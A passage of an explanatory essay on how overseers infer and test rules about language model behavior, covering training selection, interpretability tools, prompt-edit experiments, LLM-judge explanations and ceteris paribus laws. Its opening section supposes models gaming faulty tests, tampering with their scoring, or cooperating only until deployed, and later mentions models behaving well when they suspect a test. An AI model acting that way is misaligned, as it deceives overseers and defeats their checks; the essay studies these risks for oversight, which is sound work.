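Facts about how a model's behavior developed can also support a rule. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's actions, and training strengthens the computations that led to high scores. The tendencies that survive training are therefore largely those whose effects on behavior helped preserve them. An explanation that appeals to this process, called behavioral selection, is causal. But it concerns the history of the model's weights rather than how the model computes a response, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not count it as mechanistic.

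Suppose a coding model earned points in training for every automated test its programs passed, and an overseer observes that it rarely hands over a program that fails a test. Selection in training explains this rule and suggests where it may mislead her. Some tests are faulty, and the model earned points for passing those too. So even before seeing a case, she should expect the model to sometimes write code that satisfies a faulty test when it should report the fault.

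However, selection cannot distinguish between tendencies that lead to the same behavior in training, even if they could lead to very different behavior afterward. One model might pass the tests because it seeks a high score for its own sake, and it might tamper with its scoring if it got the chance. Another might have some unrelated goal and score well only because developers deploy high-scoring models, and it might stop cooperating once it was in use. A third might have separate habits, each suited to one kind of task. It would probably behave as before on familiar tasks, but its behavior on unfamiliar ones would be hard to predict.

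To choose between them, the overseer has to consider other things, such as which tendencies the model had already learned from human writing and which are simplest for a network to encode. The order of events also matters, because training can't reward a trick the model never tries. If developers retrain or discard models that misbehave in testing, they add another round of selection, which removes bad tendencies that show up in the tests and leaves any that don't.

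### Do tools for reading internals improve predictions?

If several mechanisms fit the same behavior, examining the model's internals seems the natural way to decide between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three existing tools help with this. All three read activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary words.
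- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few active features, each with a short label.

In the test, a language model acting as predictor read a prompt, Gemma's response and a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change the rate of some behavior by at least 30 percentage points. It estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool. Karvonen and colleagues had already run the edited prompts, so they knew which of the 1,294 claims were true. The scores are on the same scale as those for Sam and colleagues' formula, where guessing scores 0.5.

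| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Allowing more tool uses didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. The result was the same when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

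The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had an effect.

In one case the descriptions helped. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must answer in natural language. From the transcript alone, the predictor put the probability at 50 percent. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor lowered its estimate to 25 percent. Gemma's recommendation did not change when the prompt was edited.

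In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would not matter. But the behavior disappeared when the investigator changed the default, because Gemma had copied the name from there.

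A description can thus be accurate about an activation's content and still suggest the wrong cause. The autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behavior, but almost never stated a connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the 479 claims in one subset whose edit did change the behavior, and found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behavior for only 3 of them (0.6 percent). The figure was still only 1.2 percent when they searched the descriptions of every token in the transcripts, not just those the predictor had chosen.

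Vaguer clues were more common, appearing for 47 percent of claims whose edit mattered and 30 percent of those whose edit did not. But they mostly repeated information already in the transcript, and adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised its score by only 0.001.

Researchers may not always need these tools to come up with hypotheses to check by other means, though defenders often describe that as the tools' strength. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of an odd behavior. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Two older Claude models, given only a description of each behavior, named the same cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are few, and the tools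 may still be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts.

### What a model represents and what drives it

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a success for activation oracles that at first seems to conflict with these results. The test used 489 multiple-choice questions about responses that Qwen3.6-27B had yet to write. For example, if the prompt asked for a joke, the question might be whether the response would open with a greeting, a question to the user or the joke itself. An activation oracle got 71 percent right, while GLM-5.3, a larger model that saw only the prompt, got 48 percent. Besides having access to activations, the oracle had spent a fifth of its training predicting responses of this sort. But its lead is large, and it makes sense that activations would help, because the model computes its response from them and they may already contain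 information about how it will begin.

Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task, because the activations from one run show only what the model computed for the prompt it received. To know what it would have computed for another prompt, one must either run that prompt or understand how the weights turn prompts into activations. In the gearbox comparison, activations are like a photograph of the gears, which may show which way the wheel is about to turn but not which gear drives which.

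The same paper contains a test closer to the one that Karvonen and colleagues ran. The model has just agreed with a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a dispute, and the task is to judge whether it would have reached the same conclusion if the user had kept that opinion private. In one comparison on 400 such cases, the activation oracle scored 0.638 and GLM-5.3, which read the transcript, scored 0.697. Across five tests of oversight, including this one, the oracle averaged 0.796 and GLM-5.3 averaged 0.828. So the oracle was better than the transcript reader at predicting features of a response, but worse at judging what the response depended on or whether the response was honest.

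This gap may not be permanent. After Qwen was trained further to answer questions about its own behavior, the oracle scored 0.829 on the new model's versions of the dispute cases, compared with 0.799 for GLM-5.3. The training may have made the relevant information easier to read from the activations, but it also changed the model's responses, and the paper does not establish the cause.

The distinction also explains why the same kinds of tools do well in a common test, where researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word that it must not reveal. A good strategy is to look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt. The secret word will be one of them, so naming what the model represents almost solves the problem. When a behavior arises naturally, its cause is typically visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is to pick it out from everything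 else there. A list of active concepts does little to help. Karvonen and colleagues therefore warn that success with implanted quirks may not carry over to ordinary behavior.

The further training gave Qwen a separate role, the "observer", in which it answers questions about what it does in its normal role. The observer averaged 0.907 on the five oversight tests, while two larger outside models with the same training scored 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that access to a model's own computations can help, but the evidence is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. Even where the observer succeeds, it doesn't give the overseer a mechanism. She learns that the model probably lied, but not how the model works or when the observer will be wrong.

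None of this refutes the mechanist, who never claimed that reading activations was enough. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare reading activations to working out a word from the ripples its block letters make when thrown into a pond. Good enough equipment might make this possible, but the pond doesn't use the word. To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the behavior changes as expected. For Gemma, they could record the activations at the parameter names when the names are `a` and `b`, insert those activations when the names are `max` and `min`, and check whether the error disappears.

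Karvonen and colleagues excluded such methods because the task was to predict the effect of an edit, and a predictor that could alter the prompt or the activations could have come close to running the experiment itself. Their negative result therefore applies to tools that only read activations. It leaves open whether a mechanism established by intervening on a model's internals would help someone predict new cases.

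This evidence also comes from cases where reading the model's internals was least necessary, since anyone able to query Gemma could have tried the prompt edits. Reading internals would be most valuable where no prompt edit can answer the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so, but nobody can yet check the tools' results in those cases.

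## Whether experiments on prompts can isolate a cause

An overseer who can query a model can test a rule by editing prompts, without examining the model's internals. The test isolates a cause only if the edit changes the factor named in the rule and nothing else that affects the behavior.

Pearl's causal ladder sorts questions by the evidence they need. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to research on models' activations, but it fits prompts just as well. For the rule about parameter names, its three rungs are:

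1. Association: do scripts whose parameter names suggest a range tend to get responses with the error? A collection of ordinary prompts can answer this.
2. Intervention: does changing the names change the error rate? Someone has to change them to find out.
3. Counterfactual: would this particular wrong response have been right if the names had been different?

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not support a claim on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers about models' internals and found that roughly half could be read as saying more than the method had established.

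Questions on the top rung are hard to answer because nobody can observe the same response under two prompts. The rates on the second rung still limit the answer, and they nearly settle it when the effect is very large. Gemma misstated the range of `randomNum` in 87 percent of responses with the original names and in 3 percent with `a` and `b`. Even if every response that is wrong with `a` and `b` would also be wrong with the original names, those responses account for only 3 of the 87 points. So if the measured rates are exact, at least 96 percent of the wrong responses would have been right after the renaming. The request to find bugs had a moderate effect, lowering the rate to 43 percent, and the same reasoning shows only that it would have corrected between 50 and 65 percent of the wrong responses.

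### Rules drawn from a judge's past decisions

Many companies use a language model to judge text, for example to flag harmful requests. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) summarizes such a judge's decisions in a list of rules. Its method, GloVE, starts from explanations of single decisions. In one case, the judge wrongly labeled as harmful a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking.

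1. A separate language model lists concepts that favor each verdict, such as "distressing imagery" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. A program called LIME removes words at random to estimate which ones influenced the verdict. Here "cut off" counted toward harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" toward harmless.
3. Another language model discards any concept that these words do not support. The result is an explanation of the form "harmful because of distressing imagery, despite the culinary context".
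4. GloVE groups similar concepts from many such explanations and replaces each group with a common label. After several rounds, each remaining concept becomes a rule.

In seven collections used to test harm detection, the rules agreed with two judges, Granite Guardian on 71 to 98 percent of texts and LlamaGuard on 57 to 97 percent. Some of these collections contain only harmful requests, so a rule that labeled everything harmful would also agree with a good judge almost every time. On XSTest, which is harder because it includes safe requests that sound dangerous, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 74 percent of texts and with LlamaGuard on 60 percent.

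These rules rest mainly on observation. LIME does alter words, but no step removes a concept from a text and resubmits the text to the judge. Gajcin and colleagues describe the verified concepts as sufficient to flip the verdict, although the verifying model only checks whether the important words support each concept. Testing whether distressing imagery affects the verdict would require rewriting the question about the fish without that imagery and submitting the new version to the judge.

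One of their tests suggests how the rules can fail. They pasted unrelated text around passages from one collection, and Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points while the accuracy of the rules rose by 4. They count this as a sign that the rules are robust, but the rules are supposed to describe the judge, whose behavior had changed. If the 100 sampled passages were typical of the collection, the rules and the judge must have disagreed on at least about a third of the padded passages, compared with 17 percent of the originals.

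### Rules drawn from edits

Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, work on the second rung, intervention. An atomic concept edit adds, removes or replaces one concept in a prompt, for example by replacing a sheep in a field with a goat. A language model proposes and makes the edits, the target model responds, and an automatic rater scores the response 1 if it meets a chosen goal and 0 otherwise. The goals were short answers, wrong answers to mathematics problems, and images that don't match their prompts.

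The method then looks for a written list of good and bad editing strategies, π, that makes success as likely as possible:

max over π of E_x [ E_a [ f(M(φ(x, a))) ] ], with a drawn from p(a | x, t, π)

Here x is a prompt, t is the goal, a is an edit, φ(x, a) is the edited prompt, M is the target model and f is the rater. The formula averages the rater's score over prompts and over the edits that someone following the list would make.

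Trying every candidate list on the target model would take a lot of computation, so Kalibhat and colleagues replace this objective with one that takes less. They give a candidate list to another language model, the surrogate classifier, which uses it to predict the scores of edits they have already tried. They keep the list that gives the most accurate predictions, have a language model revise it based on the mistakes, and repeat. On edits set aside for testing, predictions made with the final lists were 67 to 78 percent accurate for mathematics and 87 to 97 percent accurate for answer length.

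They also tried the lists on new prompts, allowing up to four edits in a row. Edits made without a list led GPT-5 to answer 13 percent of the mathematics problems wrongly, compared with 62 percent for edits guided by the list. Across 14 combinations of model and goal, they report an average relative increase of 1.86, which means that success with the lists averaged about 2.9 times the success rate without them. One combination, o4-mini on mathematics, rose from 10 to 87 percent, and without it the average increase would be about 1.4.

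This is good evidence that the lists work as wholes, but weaker evidence for any single strategy. For example, GPT-5's list includes adding a variable that the problem does not need. We can't tell from the overall success rate how much this strategy contributed, or whether it matters that the variable is irrelevant rather than that it makes the prompt longer. Each score also records only what happened after an edit, not how much the edit changed the rate of the behavior on that prompt.

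The method that Karvonen and colleagues used to study `randomNum`, called CHIVE, measures that change directly. It works in four stages:

1. Sample: collect 30 responses from the target model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them taken from real conversations.
2. Screen: have an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of the responses to a prompt. The investigator writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behavior, and this question stays fixed from then on.
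3. Investigate: the investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects new responses, and another model answers the fixed question about every response.
4. Verify: a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and only explanations with high scores are kept.

A CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars. It produces interventional evidence, but it edits only a single prompt, so the evidence is much better for one script than for scripts in general. Kalibhat and colleagues cover many prompts but learn less about each.

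### What thirty responses can show

The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses before the parameters were renamed and in 1 of 30 afterward, a difference of 83 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.867 × 0.133 / 30 + 0.033 × 0.967 / 30) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points, which gives a rough 95 percent interval of 70 to 97 points. Smaller effects are much harder to measure. For a behavior that occurs about half the time, the standard error is 13 points, so an effect of 20 points could easily be due to chance.

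Karvonen and colleagues allow for this by leaving a wide gap between their two labels. They label a claim that an edit matters "true" if the measured change was at least 50 points and "false" if it was at most 15, and they discard everything in between. With 30 responses per prompt, an edit with no effect on a behavior that occurs half the time would almost never produce a measured change of 50 points, though about a quarter of such edits would fall in the discarded range. They used only 10 responses per prompt for training data, so about 4 percent of such edits would be labeled "true" by chance.

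The starting rate is itself biased, because CHIVE selects a behavior partly for being common in the first 30 responses, then uses the same responses to measure how common it is. Behaviors that were unusually frequent by chance are more likely to be selected, and their rates will tend to fall in the next sample whatever the edit. Sampling the unedited prompt again would remove this bias. The bias can't explain the result for `randomNum`, because the error appeared in 28 of 30 new responses when the investigator kept the names and removed the rest of the script.

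### What the filters remove

Karvonen and colleagues applied three filters that rely on language models before using the claims as a test. One keeps only behaviors with a concrete cause. It would reject an explanation that a model picks a certain name for a character whenever a story contains three particular elements. Another has an agent redo the edit from a short description and keeps the claim only if the effect recurs. The third removes edits that changed more than one factor.

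| Target model | All claims | Concrete cause (and balanced labels) | Effect recurred | Single factor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 4,433 | 1,637 | 1,433 | 1,294 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,041 | 1,870 | 1,666 | 1,497 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3,972 | 1,309 | 1,173 | 1,076 |

Only 27 to 37 percent of the claims remained. Some of the loss came from balancing true and false claims, but most of the discarded claims failed the requirement for a concrete cause. The largest model had the fewest claims left, and Karvonen and colleagues say that more capable models produce fewer behaviors with a concrete cause.

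The filters make sense for comparing methods of prediction, since we can't expect any method to predict arbitrary effects. But they removed most of the cases where a model's behavior has no simple cause, so the remaining claims can't show how often it has one. An overseer who saw only those claims would think models' behavior is more orderly than it is.

Karvonen and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their main analyses on all the claims. The interpretability tools still did not help, and models trained to predict the effects of edits did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. The trained models did better mostly on claims with vague causes, where the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Opus scored 0.822. Guessing would score 0.5. Training can therefore improve predictions even when the cause of a behavior is not clearly defined.

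Even with the filters removed, the data leaves out any behavior that occurs in fewer than 30 percent of responses, because the screening step passes over it. Many of the behaviors that worry overseers are rarer than that. The labels exclude further cases. If an edit completely eliminates a behavior that occurred 40 percent of the time, the change falls between the thresholds for true and false.

### When one edit changes several things

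Collecting more responses reduces chance error, but it doesn't help if the edit changed something besides the intended factor. This is the main threat to experiments on prompts, because the parts of a text depend on one another. A politer request is usually longer. A more urgent one may also sound more emotional, and a simpler one may leave out details. Even changing "father" to "mother" in a prompt about a father and his son requires changing "his" to "her".

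In one of CHIVE's investigations, Gemma was given a headline about a television star who gave the crew more than expected, and had to write the story's introduction. It wrote about secret donations and scholarships. The donations disappeared when the investigator replaced "Crew" with "Fans", and the investigation concluded that Gemma writes about charity when the people who benefit are a concrete group. But "gave the fans more than expected" is also a common way to praise a performance, so the edit changed the likely meaning of "gave" as well. Replacing "Crew" with "Poor" would help separate these explanations, because the poor are not a concrete group but giving to them is still charity.

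*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that careful editing alone does not remove the difficulty. In its opening dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well and asks him to try again. When he gets the result she predicted, she takes it as proof that she was right. But she accepted an action as an intervention on B alone only when it confirmed her prediction, so no result could have proved her wrong.

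They prove that this circularity follows from four requirements that each seem reasonable:

- An action that has exactly the effects a causal model predicts for some intervention counts as that intervention.
- An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
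- An action that creates a dependence the model rules out does not count as an intervention at all.

Any result consistent with the model's structure matches its prediction for some intervention, perhaps a strange one on several variables at once. The first two requirements mean that the action must count as that intervention and not as one whose prediction failed. Every model that fits the ordinary data therefore passes every experiment. To avoid this, investigators must give up one of the requirements and accept that some results will refute the model. They could, for example, insist that each action changes only one variable.

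Another of their examples shows why naming a factor may not be enough to determine the effect of changing it. Suppose a score for heart disease averages twice a person's LDL cholesterol, minus their HDL cholesterol, and that the two kinds vary independently with equal variance. In ordinary data, people whose total cholesterol is one unit higher have scores half a unit higher on average. But adding one unit of LDL raises the score by 2, while adding one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. The effect of raising total cholesterol therefore depends on how much of the increase is LDL and how much is HDL.

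"What happens if the user is more polite?" may be the same kind of question. An overseer could add "please", an apology or a paragraph of compliments, and each might have a different effect. As with the parameter names, she has to decide which edits count before seeing the results. Jørgensen and colleagues think this matters more when a language model proposes experiments and judges the results, because people and models may not share the same unstated idea of what counts as changing only one thing. CHIVE usefully hides the results from the model that describes each edit and flags those that changed several factors, so that model cannot reject an edit because the outcome was inconvenient.

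### Controls that help

The simplest control is to change the same factor in several ways, as the investigator did by trying `a` and `b` as well as `multiplier` and `offset`. This works best when the edits have different side effects. Three polite rewrites that are all twice as long as the original would not separate the effect of politeness from the effect of length.

To check whether a side effect of an edit matters, an overseer can reproduce it without changing the factor being tested. If making a prompt politer also makes it longer, for example, she can lengthen the prompt without making it politer. Better still, she can vary both. Suppose hypothetically that refusals fall from 50 to 20 percent when she rewrites a short, blunt request as a long, polite one. She then tests a short, polite request and a long, blunt one.

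| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 50% | 22% |
| Polite | 48% | 20% |

The extra length lowers refusals by 28 points, while politeness lowers them by only 2. From the original comparison alone, she would have attributed all 30 points to politeness. She would need several hundred responses per version to measure these effects well.

Some edits avoid most side effects by rearranging the text instead of rewriting it. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its written reasoning, the model cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end without changing any words, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Choosing two shows at random would include it about 4 times in 30, so popularity seems to have added little.

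Researchers can also measure a rewrite's side effects directly. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, have a language model label each text for a set of concepts before and after a rewrite. They keep the rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. If a rewrite fails, the model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times.

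This check catches only changes to concepts on the list. In the paper's example, the aim is to remove sensitivity to light from a description of a patient whose strong headache gets worse in the light. In the rewritten description, the patient has had a strong headache since this morning. This removes the sensitivity to light but adds when the headache began, which could also affect a diagnosis. If the list has no concept for timing, the check will miss the addition. The same model also writes and labels the texts, so it may fail to label changes it introduced.

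None of these controls guarantees that an edit isolated one cause. Each rules out particular alternatives, and an overseer has to think of an alternative before she can test it. She can be fairly confident in the rule about parameter names because the edits were small and different replacements gave consistent results. For a broad factor such as tone, she would need many more edits to be equally confident.

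### Training models on the experiments

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict their own behavior. They showed a model one of its responses, described an edit to the prompt and asked whether the behavior would change. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions from experiments that Claude Opus ran, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 from experiments it ran on itself. Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including some from simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior. They came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's score on every set.

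The training also helped the model judge whether a hint in the prompt had changed its answer, although the training had not covered this task. The hint was either the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a dispute or a suggested answer to an exam question. The table gives the share of cases in which each model said that removing the hint would change its answer.

| Model and hint | Hint mattered: before training | Hint mattered: after | Hint did not matter: before training | Hint did not matter: after |
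|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 100% | 82% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam | 99% | 83% | 99% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam | 19% | 45% | 1% | 1% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, so its answers were useless. Afterward it could largely tell the two kinds of opinion case apart. The larger model rarely raised a false alarm, but even after training it missed 89 percent of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict. Its estimated probabilities ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers suggest, so an overseer would do better to set her own threshold on those probabilities than to rely on its "no."

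Training models to explain themselves worked less well. The models learned to write reports like those from CHIVE's investigations, which name causes and cite the edits that support them. When asked why it had given an answer that matched the user's opinion, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the opinion as the cause in 84 percent of cases where it had affected the answer and in 82 percent of cases where it had not. The model had learned to name a conspicuous cause but not to recognize when it applied. The larger model did improve, from 59 to 68 percent accuracy across both kinds of hint.

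Karvonen and colleagues then gave the explanations to five other models, called simulators, and asked them to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest less accurate. The strong simulators could already predict well from the transcript, and the explanations misled them because their specific, confident claims about edits were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that self-explanations do help, but mostly for decisions about people described by a few listed details. Those descriptions contain fewer possible causes than an open-ended conversation does.

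These reports could mislead an overseer in the same way. An investigator who reports that renaming the parameters cut the error rate to 3 percent has run that experiment, but a trained model can write the same sentence without running anything. The overseer should therefore treat the model's claim as a suggested experiment and run it herself.

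## What exceptions show about a rule

An overseer's own experiment may turn up an exception to her rule. An exception is a case that meets the rule's stated condition but in which the behavior differs from what the rule predicts. Woodward distinguishes exceptions from cases that don't meet the condition, to which the rule doesn't apply. A script in a language without named parameters is therefore not an exception to the rule about parameter names.

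Behavioral rules are about rates, so a single odd response isn't an exception. If a rule predicts a behavior in 90 percent of responses, about 1 in 10 should lack it. There is an apparent exception only when the behavior's rate in some context is far from the predicted rate.

### Four sources of an apparent exception

| Source | What has happened | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|---|
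| Sampling noise | The rule is right, but this batch of responses was unusual | Submit the same prompt again | The predicted rate returns |
| A case outside the rule's range | The rule fails at this value of the cited factor | Move the factor back toward values already tested and change nothing else | The rule becomes accurate again |
| An interfering factor | Something else in the situation weakens or blocks the effect | Remove the suspected factor here, and add it to a case where the rule held | The rule holds without the factor and fails with it |
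| A wrongly identified cause | The behavior depends on something that usually accompanies the cited factor | Return to a case where the rule seemed to hold and change only the cited factor | The behavior stays the same |

Strictly, an interfering factor also puts a case outside the rule's range, since the range covers background conditions as well as factor values. But interference needs a different remedy from a factor value that is out of range. Someone who has stretched a spring too far needs a new formula for long stretches, while someone who has heated the spring can let it cool and use the old formula.

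In the `randomNum` results, the names `upper` and `lower` produced the error less often than `max` and `min`, and may lie near the edge of the range where the rule's figure holds. The request to find bugs roughly halved the error rate and looks like an interfering factor.

If a behavior returns when a factor is removed, that alone does not show that the factor interfered with the rule. Removing the request to find bugs raises the error rate from 43 to 87 percent, but this would also happen if only the request mattered and the names had no effect. The overseer can rule this out only because renaming the parameters nearly eliminates the error when the prompt contains no such request.

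In the earlier example, an overseer who blames careless indentation for the error will find exceptions whenever a careless programmer happens to choose clear names. If she fixes the indentation in a script that produces the error and the error continues, she knows that she has the wrong cause.

### When chance produces an exception

Suppose a rule predicts a behavior in 90 percent of responses, and in a new context an overseer finds it in only 22 of 30. If the true rate is 90 percent, the probability of 22 or fewer is

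Σ C(30, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1³⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.008, summing over k from 0 to 22

or about 0.8 percent. If this was the only context she tested, chance is a poor explanation. But if she tested 20 contexts and the rule is right about all of them, the probability of at least one result this low is

1 − (1 − 0.0078)²⁰ ≈ 0.14.

About one overseer in seven would therefore find an "exception" to a perfectly accurate rule.

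She could use a stricter cutoff. A count of 21 or fewer has only a 0.2 percent chance of occurring in any one context, and about a 4 percent chance of occurring in at least one of the 20. But she would miss more real exceptions. If the true rate in some context is 70 percent, she would detect it about 72 percent of the time with a cutoff of 22, but only about 57 percent of the time with a cutoff of 21.

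A better approach is to collect 100 new responses in the suspicious context and count 80 or fewer as an exception. A true rate of 90 percent would give a count that low about 0.2 percent of the time, while a true rate of 70 percent would do so about 99 percent of the time. She should leave out the original 30 responses, because she picked this context for its low result.

One of the apparent exceptions for `randomNum` may be noise. When the investigator added a comment explaining the parameters, the error appeared in 22 of 30 responses. If the true rate was still 87 percent, a count that low would occur about 4 percent of the time for a single edit, and the investigator tried several, which makes it more likely that at least one would produce such a count by chance.

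### "Other things being equal"

Economists say that a product's price rises when demand rises and supply stays constant, other things being equal. Without that hedge, which philosophers often call *ceteris paribus*, the statement is false, because a natural disaster may disrupt the market or sellers may not know that demand has risen. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, doubt that the hedge helps, because nobody can list everything that might interfere. If the hedge means "so long as nothing interferes", the statement may become the trivial claim that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

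This charge applies to only one meaning of the hedge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes a comparative meaning, which requires other factors to be the same in the two cases compared, from an exclusive meaning, which requires disturbing factors to be absent. "More alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely, other things being equal" is comparative. Researchers can test such claims by random assignment without knowing what the other factors are, and they make the same kind of comparison when they edit a prompt. "Planets have elliptical orbits, other things being equal" is exclusive because it requires that no force except the sun's gravity make a significant difference.

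Even a hedge that excludes other influences is harmless if someone can state it completely. Earman and Roberts discuss Hempel's example of two bodies that attract each other by gravity. To predict their motion from Newton's laws, one can assume that the total force on each body equals the gravitational pull of the other. That excludes magnetism, friction and every other force without having to list them. But nobody knows of a quantity that adds up all the influences on a model's response, so an overseer who writes "unless something interferes" usually hasn't fully specified what is excluded.

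Earman and Roberts worry that people who leave a rule's exceptions open can adjust them as results come in. An astrologer can say that birth time determines personality, other things being equal, and then insist that only trained astrologers know when the connection holds. Earman and Roberts therefore want a law's content stated before anyone tests it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Someone boasts that they can run a four-minute mile but responds to each failure with a new excuse, such as "except on this track", so the boast commits them to nothing.

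### Must each exception have its own explanation?

In 1995, the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey defended hedged laws by comparing the hedge to a cheque. Whoever asserts a hedged law promises that some other factor will explain each exception, and the law is worthless if nobody can keep that promise. The factor must also be independent, meaning it must explain something besides the law's failure. For example, an overseer might explain an exception by supposing that the request to find bugs makes Gemma trace code more carefully. She would then need other evidence of this, such as Gemma making fewer mistakes about functions whose parameter names are not misleading.

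This requirement rules out the runner's excuses, but it also allows absurd laws. Earman and Roberts consider "All spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal". A rubber ball doesn't conduct because of its molecular structure, which also explains some of its thermal properties. The same is true of every other sphere that doesn't conduct, so the law meets the requirement even though shape has nothing to do with conductivity.

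An overseer could give the same defense of the rule "prompts that mention Tuesday produce the `randomNum` error, other things being equal". Whenever such a prompt doesn't produce the error, an independent fact explains why, usually that the prompt doesn't contain the function.

The proposal never requires the cited factor to be relevant to the outcome. Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can add this requirement without already relying on the idea of a law. But an interventionist can do so by deleting "Tuesday" and checking whether the error rate changes. It is therefore sensible to demand an independent explanation for each exception to a rule that has already passed an interventionist test, but this demand can't replace the test.

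### Does invariance make the hedge unnecessary?

Woodward thinks a rule that passes the interventionist test needs no hedge. In *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law* (2002), he argues that the search for hedged laws rests on mistaken ideas about the role of laws in explanation. One of his examples is the claim that a drug causes recovery from a certain kind of tumor. The claim doesn't imply that everyone who takes the drug recovers, so it needs no hedge to account for patients who don't. Doctors can test the claim by randomly assigning patients to receive the drug or not.

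In his 2000 paper, Woodward also recommends recording a rule's limits separately from the rule. Physicists expect general relativity to fail below the Planck length, a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus. Adding "above the Planck length" to its equations might remove every exception, but it wouldn't improve the explanation of why the sun bends starlight. The longer version still doesn't specify what would happen at smaller distances.

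Vague limits on where a rule applies do little harm if they are stated separately from the rule. Political scientists, for example, say that rational choice models work best when the stakes are high and few people are involved. They can still apply such a model to a clearly suitable case. Writing the same vague limits into the model's principles would make it unclear exactly what the principles claimed.

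Henschen (2015), in *Ceteris Paribus Conditions and the Interventionist Account of Causality*, replies that one can define the hedge in Woodward's own terms. On his definition, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y under three conditions, which he treats as the content of "other things being equal". For the renaming of `max` and `min`, they would be roughly as follows:

- Causes that the investigator has listed stay constant, such as the rest of the script and the sampling settings.
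- Minor causes are negligible, such as the rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is.
- Unlisted causes are absent. For example, the company doesn't update the model between the two batches of responses.

Henschen grants that nobody can be certain all three hold. Random assignment helps with the listed causes but can never rule out an unlisted one. He gives the example of inflation, where researchers cannot find two economies similar enough to compare. An overseer who runs a fixed copy of a model avoids this problem, although her edits can still have side effects.

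The disagreement is partly about words, since Henschen accepts that causal claims can have exceptions. But his hedge, "other things being equal", is much harder to abuse than "unless something interferes". When an overseer changes only the parameter names in a new script, the rest of it stays constant. If the error rate doesn't change, she can't say that other things were unequal unless she suspects an unlisted cause, and then she has to look for it.

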